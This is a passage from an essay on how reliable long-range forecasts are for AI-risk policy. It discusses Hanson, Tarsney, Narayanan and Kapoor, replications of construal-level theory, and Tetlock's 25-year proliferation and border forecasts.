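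The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. In her view, people should ask where their attention will do the most good, and a sufficiently terrible outcome can deserve preparation even if it is unlikely. This seems right, but making that comparison requires at least a rough idea of the probabilities, and Nordmann's best point was that careless writers hide that they have none. A writer can address both concerns by keeping speculative claims conditional and saying how likely the condition is.

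### Small steps or an early start

Popper's answer to ignorance was "piecemeal social engineering", in which governments tackle one recognised problem at a time, watch for side effects and correct their mistakes. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar case in "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959). He argued that officials can't list every goal, policy and consequence, so they compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. They know roughly how the present policy works, which makes the effects of a small change easier to predict. If they are wrong, the change is small and they can reverse it. People who disagree about ultimate values can often agree on the next step.

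In 1964 another political scientist, Yehezkel Dror, replied that muddling through works only when existing policies are fairly satisfactory and the problems and the means of dealing with them stay much the same. Transformative technology violates at least the last two conditions almost by definition. Small steps also fail when a mistake is irreversible, or when the problem grows faster than officials can learn from each step.

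Hanson applied the case for patience to AI in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He argued that useful safety work needs concrete designs, that people will know more later, and that resources they save now will grow in the meantime. He also worried that years of premature warnings would teach the public to ignore later ones. He still wanted some people to keep asking whether it is time to do more, but he thought a dozen might be enough.

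Hanson's point about resources can be illustrated with a million dollars invested at 5% a year, which becomes 4.3 million in thirty years. If AI has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, there is an 86% chance that it hasn't come by then and the money is still useful, so waiting yields about 3.7 million on average. If the chance is 5% a year, the money is still useful only 21% of the time and the average falls to 0.93 million, slightly less than the original sum. Waiting is better, roughly, when the return on savings is higher than the yearly chance that AI arrives. People also learn in the meantime, which strengthens his case, but some early work has benefits that grow too, such as training people who then train others.

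Hanson accepted an important exception. If AI might arrive as suddenly as in the foom scenario, people have to prepare early because they can't tell when it will be too late. He still thought such a jump unlikely.

The case for lead time holds whenever preparation takes longer than the warning lasts, even if the technology doesn't arrive suddenly. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, used in fridges and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol thirteen years later, and the ozone layer is still recovering. If a problem takes fifteen years to prepare for and gives clear signs only five years ahead, people who wait for the signs will be ten years late. Hanson said that the time to build a research field is just before people need it, and by that test his timeline of at least a century would have had people start far too late.

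### What early planners achieved

History might show whether planning decades ahead works. In 2013 Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, wanted to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had asked how people should act on the worry that AI might be unfriendly when they know so little about it. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) agreed to make the objection behind this question as strong as they could before replying to it. Jonah Sinick then looked for past attempts to plan for later decades. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) describes the first few cases and states that they don't support any confident conclusions.

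More than a century ago, the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius worked out how the Earth's temperature depends on carbon dioxide, and scientists still use his equation. But he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to be good for humanity. Popper would have expected him to do better on the physics than on what society would do. His error about the benefits matters more for planning, because people who trusted him and burned more coal to help humanity would probably have done harm.

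Sinick's other cases are harder to score. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. Nearly fifty years after his death, this had not happened, and Sinick blamed Wiener's attachment to one big idea. Sinick expected to find that *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, had failed too, but after reading it he decided that both its critics and its defenders had misrepresented it. Its central claim was that if use of resources kept growing exponentially, society would probably collapse by 2100. That conditional claim can't yet count as a success or a failure.

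The economist Lant Pritchett gave a more encouraging example, a think tank in India backed by the Ford Foundation. By his account, it seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but when the 1991 economic crisis came, it had already influenced most of the officials who responded. Pritchett put the benefit to India in the trillions of dollars. Sinick couldn't find anyone to confirm the story, which would otherwise be an excellent argument for starting work years before it is needed.

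The physicist Leo Szilard seems to be the best example of successful foresight. He patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and tried to keep the idea from Nazi Germany. Sinick wasn't impressed, because anything that releases so much energy is obviously dangerous and Szilard had already fled the Nazis. MIRI then commissioned a much longer study from Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, and summarised her findings in *New report* (2015).

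Grace credits Szilard with several important correct predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than existing ones. His actions achieved less, since his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. The patent's purpose is also unclear. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, a historian of nuclear secrecy, Grace raised the puzzle that patents usually make an idea more public.

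Szilard had more success persuading physicists to hold back sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Several countries started nuclear weapons programmes after the paper appeared. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project somewhat, but the project fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein's 1939 warning to President Roosevelt led to a committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

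Szilard was right about the technology and had years of lead time, but he still had little control over the outcome, which depended on what rival scientists and governments chose to do. He is also a favourable case, because people remember him for being right and are less likely to study physicists who spent the 1930s worrying about weapons that never worked.

### How long does a benefit have to last?

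Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Tarsney tests this view against the objection that such effects are too hard to predict. He assumes that someone can slightly raise the chance of a good lasting state, such as humanity's survival, and that each year an unrelated event may cancel the difference. For instance, a later disaster might destroy humanity anyway, or humanity might have recovered without help.

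In the simplest version, let $p$ be the increase in the chance of the good state, $V$ its value per year and $r$ the yearly rate at which something cancels the difference. Then

$$\text{expected benefit} = p\int_0^\infty V e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{pV}{r}$$

Tarsney estimates that a million dollars spent on vitamin A supplements saves about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Suppose that survival is worth ten billion healthy years per year, one for each of ten billion people. If a million dollars raises the chance of survival by 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, then $pV$ is 8. With $r$ at 0.1% a year, the expected benefit is 8,000 healthy years, somewhat less than the supplements provide. With $r$ at 0.01%, it is 80,000, or eight times what they provide.

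The result depends heavily on $p$, and Tarsney's own figure is deliberately cautious. He assumes that all the labour humanity will do in the next thousand years could change its chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour. He also mentions higher estimates, but warns readers not to take any of the numbers too seriously.

| Basis for the estimate | $p$ for $1 million | Highest $r$ at which survival work wins | Average time the difference must last |
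|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's share of labour | 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 0.000002% a year | 50 million years |
| High estimate for biosecurity | 8 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.08% a year | 1,250 years |
| Broad estimate for extinction risk | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10% a year | 10 years |

Tarsney also considers a future in which people settle space. The volume they reach, and so the value at stake, grows roughly with the cube of time, and halving $r$ then makes the benefit about sixteen times as large. Even with his cautious $p$, survival work is the better choice if $r$ is below about 0.0135% a year. That threshold is still hard to meet. The astronomer Martin Rees once gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a rate of about 0.7% a year, roughly fifty times the threshold.

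Uncertainty about $r$ can reverse the comparison between vitamins and survival work. In the example where $pV$ is 8, suppose there is a 99% chance that $r$ is 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it is one in a hundred million. The correct method is to average the benefits of survival work across the two cases. The unlikely case alone contributes eight million healthy years to that average, so survival work does about 800 times as much good as vitamins, and nearly all of the benefit comes from the case with a 1% chance. Putting the average $r$ into the formula instead gives only about 8,100 healthy years, which wrongly favors vitamins, because the unlikely case barely changes the average $r$.

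Tarsney therefore concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. He knows of no set of forecasts with horizons of more than a century, so there is no known record that could settle those probabilities.

The formula also doesn't show whether $p$ is positive. Arrhenius's followers would have thought it was when they burned more coal. If a plan has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is one-fifth of what it would be if the plan were certain to help. At even odds, the expected benefit is zero, however long the effects last.

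### Policy without reliable probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster could justify a probability from comparable past cases or from an accepted theory, as with asteroid orbits, but human extinction has no comparable past cases and nobody has such a theory for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they describe as a feeling with a number attached. Good scores on ordinary questions don't help much, they argue, because a forecaster could overestimate the chance of rare disasters tenfold and still score well.

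The estimates differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons its citizens could reasonably accept before it restricts what they do, and that an estimate nobody can justify is not such a reason.

In a longer essay in 2025, they recommended resilience, meaning measures that help a society cope with whatever happens, such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Like Lindblom's small steps, these measures are useful under many different forecasts and easy to correct.

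The usual reply is that refusing to estimate doesn't avoid a choice. Suppose a $10 billion policy would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe is valued at only $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. The policy is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. A government that accepts those figures and still rejects the policy as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if it never makes an estimate. In the exchange that Masrani describes, Daniel makes a similar point, that people have to deal with the uncertain parts of the future because those parts may matter most.

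In this example, the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4% are both above the 0.1% threshold, so their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the policy cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the choice would depend on which group the government believed. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against expensive policies like that.

They can also answer that a government may reject a policy because it doubts the policy would work, even if it takes the danger seriously. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers partly because they expect this to concentrate power and make society more fragile. Someone who thinks society might not survive the first serious failure will find resilience inadequate, since it depends on surviving the failure and learning from it.

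## Does thinking about the distant future become more abstract and more confident?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust probabilities about the distant future because nobody can justify them. Hanson's complaint is more specific and easier to test. He believes distance itself makes people think in simple abstractions and trust them too much, a view he took from construal-level theory. Psychologists have published hundreds of experiments on the theory, but most were small. When other researchers repeated some of them with far more people, the effects mostly shrank or vanished.

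### The original experiments

In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing ordinary things either tomorrow or next year, and to describe several of these activities in their own words. *Temporal Construal* (2003) explains that a description counted as abstract if it gave the purpose of the activity and concrete if it gave the means. For example, describing reading a science fiction book as "broadening my horizons" would count as abstract, while "flipping pages" would count as concrete. People who imagined next year gave more abstract descriptions.

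The same people then filled in the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that other psychologists had designed to measure lasting differences between people. Each item names an activity and offers two descriptions of it, one concrete and one abstract. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they choose. Liberman and Trope used 19 of the 25 items, and the people who imagined next year scored higher (*d* = 0.92).

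The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A *d* of 0.92 is a large effect for such a small change in wording. If scores follow a bell curve, it means the average person in the next-year group scored higher than about 82% of the people in the tomorrow group.

Later experiments tested for other signs of abstract thinking. People sorted 38 objects for an event such as a camping trip into fewer groups when the event was months away than when it was the coming weekend. They expected a good day a year from now to be better than a good day tomorrow, and a bad day to be worse, which resembles the polarised judgements in Hanson's far mode. They also planned 81.5 hours of studying, television and other activities for a week a year away, but only 67.5 hours for the next week, apparently forgetting that each distant activity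 would take time from the others.

### Why distance might make people more confident

Trope and Liberman accept that people usually know less about distant events and so predict them less accurately. But they argue that thinking about details often makes people hesitate. If people leave out more details as an event gets further away, their confidence may stay the same or rise while their accuracy falls.

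In one experiment, students at Tel Aviv University read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon. The experimenters told some of them that the writer had been instructed to take that side, which makes the essay poor evidence of the writer's own opinion. Of these students, those who predicted the writer's behaviour for the next day took the instruction into account and gave more moderate answers. Those who predicted it for a year later largely ignored the instruction and remained fairly sure that the writer would support withdrawal in conversations and at rallies.

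The experiment closest to Hanson's concern came later, in *Predicting the near and distant future* (Nussbaum, Liberman and Trope, 2006). People used a theory to predict the results of psychological experiments, and were more confident when they expected the experiments to take place further in the future. This looks like a mistake, because a theory doesn't become more reliable while people wait to test it. In three more studies, people predicted how well they would do on tests. For distant tests, they relied on how much they thought they knew about the subject and disregarded whether the questions would be multiple choice or open-ended.

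Nussbaum and colleagues found that people's confidence rose with distance into the future only when abstract information, such as a theory or a general ability, pointed to the outcome. That condition fits someone who expects an intelligence explosion because of Good's argument, but it doesn't obviously fit someone who extrapolates the price of solar panels and widens the error bars each year.

### Small studies and missing failures

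A small study can find a large effect by chance, and journals have tended to publish such results. The experiments that measured the effect of distance on abstraction had a median of 70 participants. If researchers divide 70 people into two equal groups, they need a *d* of at least 0.48 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals published only the results that passed, every published effect from studies of this size would be at least that large, even if distance had no effect.

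The largest review of the experiments, by Soderberg and colleagues in 2015, put the effect of temporal distance on abstraction at about 0.50. Selective publication alone could produce an effect close to that size, though this doesn't prove that it did. In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the review's data with newer corrections for publication bias and estimated that the effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. They also found many more positive results than studies of that size should have produced.

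Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) had already closely repeated two experiments on likelihood, using 115 and 120 people where the originals used 20 and 34. They did not find that unlikely events made people think more abstractly. Another disputed finding matters for Hanson's claim that people give values too much weight in distant choices. A 2008 paper reported that people judge both good and bad acts more strongly when the acts are distant, and a 2012 paper reported the opposite. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four larger studies meant to settle the disagreement. They showed no systematic effect of distance in time, though the effect of social distance matched the 2008 result.

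### The 2026 replication

Calderon and Mac Giolla organised a much larger test, in which 78 laboratories collected usable data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. They randomly assigned each person to one of four experiments, one for each kind of distance in the theory. All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form.

The team tested distance in time by giving 2,941 people the questionnaire from the 1998 study. It tested distance in space by repeating a 2006 study in which people imagined living in a nearby or a distant city. Swedish participants, for example, imagined a flat just outside Gothenburg or one in Kiruna, over 1,200 kilometres away. The team found no suitable earlier studies for likelihood or social distance, so it adapted the same method. People in the likelihood test imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or a 5% chance of getting a job and having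 to move. People in the social distance test imagined someone very like or very unlike themselves doing the activities.

| Distance | *d* in the original study | *d* in the replication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
| Likelihood | | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Social | | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

The temporal effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is less than a tenth of the original size. On average, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. With a *d* of 0.08, the average person in the next-year group scores higher than about 53% of the tomorrow group, where 50% would mean no difference. Researchers would need almost 5,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small.

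The social distance result, which seems to contradict the theory, probably comes from a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more flattering than the concrete ones, and people chose flattering descriptions more often for someone like themselves. When the team controlled for how positive the descriptions sounded, *d* went from −0.27 to 0.006. So there is no good evidence that social distance makes people think either more concretely or more abstractly.

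By the criteria the replication team had set in advance, the result of the attempt to repeat the 1998 study agreed with the original in direction but not in size. FORRT's *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed, which is a little too simple.

### Two more large tests

Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood found a larger effect in an earlier paper, *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* They registered their plan in advance and analysed the answers of 485 students at the University of California, Davis. Each student picked out the date one day or one year ahead, then imagined life at that time for a minute before filling in the questionnaire. Those who imagined life a year ahead chose 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 on average, compared with 12.60 for those who imagined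 the next day (*d* = 0.276).

Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan, with 897 people, that found the reverse. These are the four results for tomorrow against next year that matter most:

| Study | Participants | *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and Trope (1998) | 32 | 0.92 | 0.18 to 1.66 |
| Bar-Anan (2009) | 897 | −0.18 | −0.32 to −0.05 |
| Sánchez and colleagues | 485 | 0.28 | 0.10 to 0.46 |
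| Calderon and Mac Giolla | 2,941 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |

The average effect across the three large studies, weighted by precision, is a *d* of about 0.05, or about 0.11 without Bar-Anan's study. The three results differ by more than chance would easily explain, so how researchers run the experiment probably affects the result. All three effects are much smaller than the one reported in 1998.

All of these studies used one questionnaire. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science's 2025 conference in Budapest, reports a broader test. Researchers drew 20 published studies at random and repeated each with 2.5 times as many people, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below 0.10, which corresponds to a *d* below about 0.2. The random draw makes it hard to accuse the researchers of picking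 weak studies. The single success is weak evidence for the theory, because about one test in twenty succeeds by luck at the usual threshold when there is no effect.

### What the theory's defenders say

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, defends the theory and cites recent large, preregistered studies that support it. It argues that the replication included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the language they were reading. It also argues that some translations changed the meaning of the materials, and that some of the instructions meant to create distance were weak or confusing. It reports a reanalysis of some of the replication's data and a new study, both of which showed an effect of temporal distance.

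Calderon and Mac Giolla seem not to have published a reply by late 2026, but their paper already contains checks on several of these points. Inattention was certainly a problem. In the experiment on time, 21.5% of people answered wrongly when asked which date they had imagined. Dropping them leaves *d* at 0.08, though the interval then just includes zero. Some people who answered correctly may still have paid little attention to the rest, and Sánchez and colleagues did more to make their students engage. That could explain part of the gap between 0.08 and 0.28.

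The objection about language is less convincing. The laboratories used 15 languages, and independent translators checked each translation by putting it back into English. If bad translations had hidden a large effect, it should have shown up in the laboratories that used the original English. The team found no sign that results depended on language or country, and the results varied between laboratories no more than expected by chance.

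The team checked whether the instructions created enough distance by asking people from the other experiments how distant "tomorrow" or "next year" felt. The two groups' ratings differed by a *d* of 0.98. Laboratories where the gap was larger did not find larger effects on abstraction. The defenders reply, fairly, that these checks did not test the actual instructions. A person may agree that next year is far away without thinking about it while choosing how to describe painting a room. But the 1998 questionnaire also did little more than attach a date to each activity. If that is too weak to change how people think, the original result becomes harder to explain.

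The defenders have a stronger case when they object that the questionnaire is biased towards flattering descriptions. Where the two descriptions sounded equally positive, the replication found a temporal effect of 0.12 (interval 0.06 to 0.19). Even so, only five of the 19 items clearly showed the predicted effect, and another five clearly showed the opposite. The questionnaire also covers only one part of the theory, the difference between why people do something and how they do it. Scores change greatly when experimenters directly tell people to think abstractly or concretely (a *d* of 1.42), so it can detect at least that kind of change in thinking. Calderon and Mac Giolla mention recent work suggesting that a modified version might reveal larger effects of time.

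Distance in time probably makes people describe activities slightly more abstractly, perhaps by 0.1 or 0.2 on this scale under good conditions. The evidence for the other three distances is weaker still.

### From next year to 2060

Hanson is interested in forecasts of decades, but these experiments mostly compare a day with a year, and nobody knows how the effect would grow beyond that. If every tenfold increase in distance had the same effect, going from one year to thirty would add only about 0.05 to the replication's 0.08, because it multiplies the distance by 30, while going from one day to one year multiplies it by 365. If the effect instead grew in proportion to the number of years, it would be about 30 times as large at thirty years as at one. The first assumption seems more plausible, since 2055 and 2056 feel almost equally distant, but the experiments don't test either.

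The participants also differed from forecasters. In the 2026 replication, their average age was 21.6, and they thought about things like locking doors and brushing teeth. A student may have almost no picture of 2060, while someone who has studied AI for years may have a detailed one, correct or not.

Abstract thinking isn't necessarily a mistake, either. In their commentary, the defenders explain the theory by noting that abstract features change less over distance. For example, a forecaster can be much surer that people in 2060 will want to travel than of what their vehicles will look like. Trope and Liberman suggest that people learn to think abstractly about distant events because the details usually become available only later, and then do it out of habit even when they have the details. Abstract thinking was often a mistake in their experiments, because both groups had the same information.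 People who forecast 2060 do lack the details, so their mistake, if they make one, is to forget how much those details could change the outcome.

The experiments on abstraction can't show whether people make that mistake, because they measure how people describe events, not whether their predictions come true. The 2026 replication excluded the effects of distance on predictions and behaviour, so it didn't test the 2006 finding about confidence. It does cast doubt on the usual explanation for that finding, which is that distance raises confidence by making people think more abstractly. If distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of abstraction raises confidence by 0.5 standard deviations, then the resulting rise in confidence is only 0.04 standard deviations. A large effect of distance on confidence would need some other cause, unless the questionnaire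 misses most of the change in how people think.

### What is left of the far-mode argument

Hanson's two lists now look much less like a description of two modes of thought. His account requires distance to produce all the features of far mode together, but the link between distance and abstraction, the best-studied part of the account, turns out to be small. A forecast's distant target date is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster is in far mode. Construal level is also now a doubtful explanation for the inconsistent dates that AI researchers gave in surveys.

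The claim that long-range forecasts may be overconfident holds up better, partly because it requires fewer psychological assumptions than Hanson made. Long-range forecasts can be overconfident even if confidence falls with distance, as long as it falls more slowly than accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% probabilities to events one year away and 80% of them happen, then gives 70% probabilities to events twenty years away and only 55% of them happen. The forecaster is less confident about the distant events but still overconfident by 15 percentage points. We can detect this by comparing old forecasts with what happened, but not with a questionnaire about locking doors.

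## How fast does accuracy fall as forecasts reach further ahead?

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known comparison of old political forecasts with what happened. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. The book didn't show that experts do no better than chance, though many people remember it that way, and it didn't settle how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead. Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps on that question. Radical sceptics think chance events accumulate so fast that skill disappears within a few years. Moderates think skill fades at a rate that depends on the subject, so some things may still be predictable 25 years ahead.

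### One to five years

Tetlock asked each expert about four countries, two in their field and two outside it. A typical question offered three answers, for example that a country's economic growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The short-term questions covered the next one or two years, and the long-term ones mostly the next three to five.

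Tetlock measured calibration and also discrimination, which is how much of the variation in outcomes the forecasts captured. A random guesser's discrimination would be about zero. Open Philanthropy published the scores in the notes to Muehlhauser's review, and they convert to these percentages:

| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Variation in outcomes captured |
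|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

The long-term forecasts discriminated between outcomes slightly less well, but still better than chance. Muehlhauser had expected a bigger drop, because people sometimes cite the book as evidence that accuracy declines towards chance within five years. The figures aren't enough to establish a rate of decline. If discrimination kept shrinking at the same proportional rate, it would halve about every seven years for experts and about every 19 years for non-experts, and it is hard to see why knowing less about a country should make skill last longer.

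According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, the experts in the book were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. They were also little more accurate in their own fields than outsiders were. These results don't justify ignoring experts, though. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said that using the book to dismiss expert opinion about Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

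In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for experts and too easy for random guessers. Tetlock left out questions that any expert would get right, and he gave the random guessers a short list of sensible answers to choose from. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the study wasn't designed to bring out people's best work. Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity, so their public reputations weren't at stake.

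### A 25-year test

In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence political or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". But Tetlock had also asked a few people about the more distant future, and by 2022 he could check their answers.

He chose variables that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. In 1988, 13 people estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people answered the same question and also estimated the chance that parts of certain countries would secede or that certain borders would move. Four of the first group and 11 of the second counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the second counted as experts on borders. The others were well-educated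 generalists.

Each group judged 21 nuclear candidates, for a total of 42 cases. Within 25 years, five of these cases had become declared nuclear powers: India from the 1988 list, and Pakistan and North Korea from both lists. Of the 40 border and secession cases, nine had changed, including Sudan, Russia and Ukraine, and Serbia and Kosovo.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of simple rules. One rule assigns every case a 50% chance of change and always scores 0.25. Another predicts that nothing will change, so its score equals the share of cases that did change. The hardest rule to beat, the base-rate rule, uses that share as the probability of change in every case. Nobody could have used it in 1997, because it requires knowing how many cases would change over the next 25 years.

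| Topic and horizon | Share of cases that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| **Nuclear, all** | 8% | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
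| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Borders, all** | 15% | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

At 25 years, the proliferation experts had about half the error of the base-rate rule. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put a country's chance of going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the non-experts. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger that made their work important.

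The border experts had no such advantage. Both groups beat the base-rate rule by about a third at five and ten years, but by only about an eighth at 25. Their error grew by about 0.005 a year, 2.5 times as fast as on proliferation. Skill seems to have faded faster on borders. Changes become more common over longer periods, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because the base-rate rule's error rose by the same 0.08 on both topics between 5 and 25 years.

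One possible reason is that building a bomb takes years of well-understood engineering work, and specialists know which countries have started. No comparable science describes how secessions succeed. Tetlock and colleagues suggest this explanation but don't test it.

Averaging people's answers improved accuracy most for forecasts 25 years ahead. This suggests that much of the disagreement at that distance was random error, which averaging tends to cancel out.

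### Had history gone differently

To check whether the experts had just been lucky, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts against imaginary outcomes. When they counted Iran as a nuclear power from 2008, the experts' advantage grew slightly, from a *d* of 0.40 to 0.43. When they imagined an arms race in which Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired nuclear weapons, everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts still led (*d* = 0.36). In separate tests of the border forecasts, in which Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan became independent, experts and non-experts did not differ significantly.

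The proliferation experts had the best record on ordinary questions, but a nuclear war would have made them score worse than the other forecasters on the most important one. In 1997 the experts put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat at 5% over the next ten years and 11% over the next 25, while the others put it at 13% and 18%. Because no war came, the experts scored better, about 0.01 against 0.06 (lower is better). If one had broken out by 2007, they would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73.

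We can't tell from one run of history which group was closer to the truth. If the real risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues prefer a logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster a penalty of −ln(*p*) when an event they assigned probability *p* happens. Someone who said 1% gets 4.6 and someone who said 10% gets 2.3, while their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81. Forecasters who know they will be scored this way therefore have a much stronger reason not to round a small risk down to almost zero.

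### How risk accumulates

Small yearly risks compound into large ones over a long horizon. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, regardless of what happened the year before, the chance of at least one war in a century is

$$1-(1-f)^T = 1-(1-0.01)^{100} = 63.4\%$$

People make two common mistakes when working out long-term risk from yearly chances. Some add the yearly chances, which at 1% a year gives 100% for a century and an impossible 150% for 150 years. Adding works well only while the total is small. Over five years, for example, it gives 5%, and the right answer is 4.9%. Others in effect average the yearly chances and conclude that the risk over the century is also 1%. This second mistake is more dangerous because the answer looks reasonable.

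The forecasters in the 25-year study neither compounded nor added probabilities consistently. If someone gives a country a 20% chance of going nuclear within five years, compounding at a constant rate implies 36% within ten years and 67% within 25, while adding implies 40% and 100%. On average, the forecasters' answers differed from the compounded figures by 8 percentage points and from the added figures by 10. Most people who started at 10% or higher raised their later estimates too little, perhaps because they stayed too close to their first number. Tetlock and colleagues say the proliferation experts followed the compounding formula more closely, but expertise made no significant difference in their regression.

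The nuclear war forecasts allow a similar check up to a century ahead. The "implied" columns show the results of applying the formula to each group's average ten-year forecast.

| Horizon | Experts' average | Implied | Non-experts' average | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | | 13% | |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

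The non-experts seem to have badly underestimated how risk accumulates, but disagreement among them could produce much the same result. Suppose half of them saw no risk and the other half saw a 26% chance per decade. Their ten-year average would be 13%. If each person compounded the risk correctly, the average for a century would be only about 48%, because half would still say zero.

The same thing happens when one person is unsure of the yearly rate, as anyone forecasting a transformative technology must be. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be zero or 2%, which averages to 1%. The chance over a century is then 43%, compared with 63% if the yearly chance were known to be 1%. Each year that passes without the event is also evidence for the lower rate, so the forecaster should reduce next year's estimate.

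### Weaknesses of the study

Forty-seven sets of answers is a very small sample, and there are even fewer events. The five nuclear successes are really three, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice. Three of the nine border changes involve Ethiopia. The statistical tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, but a forecaster who is right about North Korea at ten years will probably be right at 25, so the results look more certain than they are.

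The forecasters had about a minute per country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and they were asked to choose zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%, so someone who saw a 4% risk gave the same answer as someone who saw none. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose the questions to give forecasters a chance. They wanted variables that changed in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, and they included only countries where change was at least imaginable. The experts did better on the three countries that went nuclear as well as on those that did not, which counts against a sceptic's claim that they only ruled out countries such as Sweden and Brazil, as any attentive newspaper reader could have done. General alarmism doesn't explain both results, because an alarmist would have given the other countries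 higher probabilities, and the experts gave them lower ones.

The study also projects its results to 50 and 100 years by fitting curves to the scores. Proliferation experts would still beat the 50% rule at 100 years, while border forecasters would stop beating it soon after 50. These projections are weak evidence because they rest on only three horizons, and because the 50% rule is easy to beat when events are rare. If countries kept going nuclear at the same rate, about 22% of the candidates would do so within 50 years, and the base-rate rule would score 0.17.

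### Accuracy on forecasting platforms

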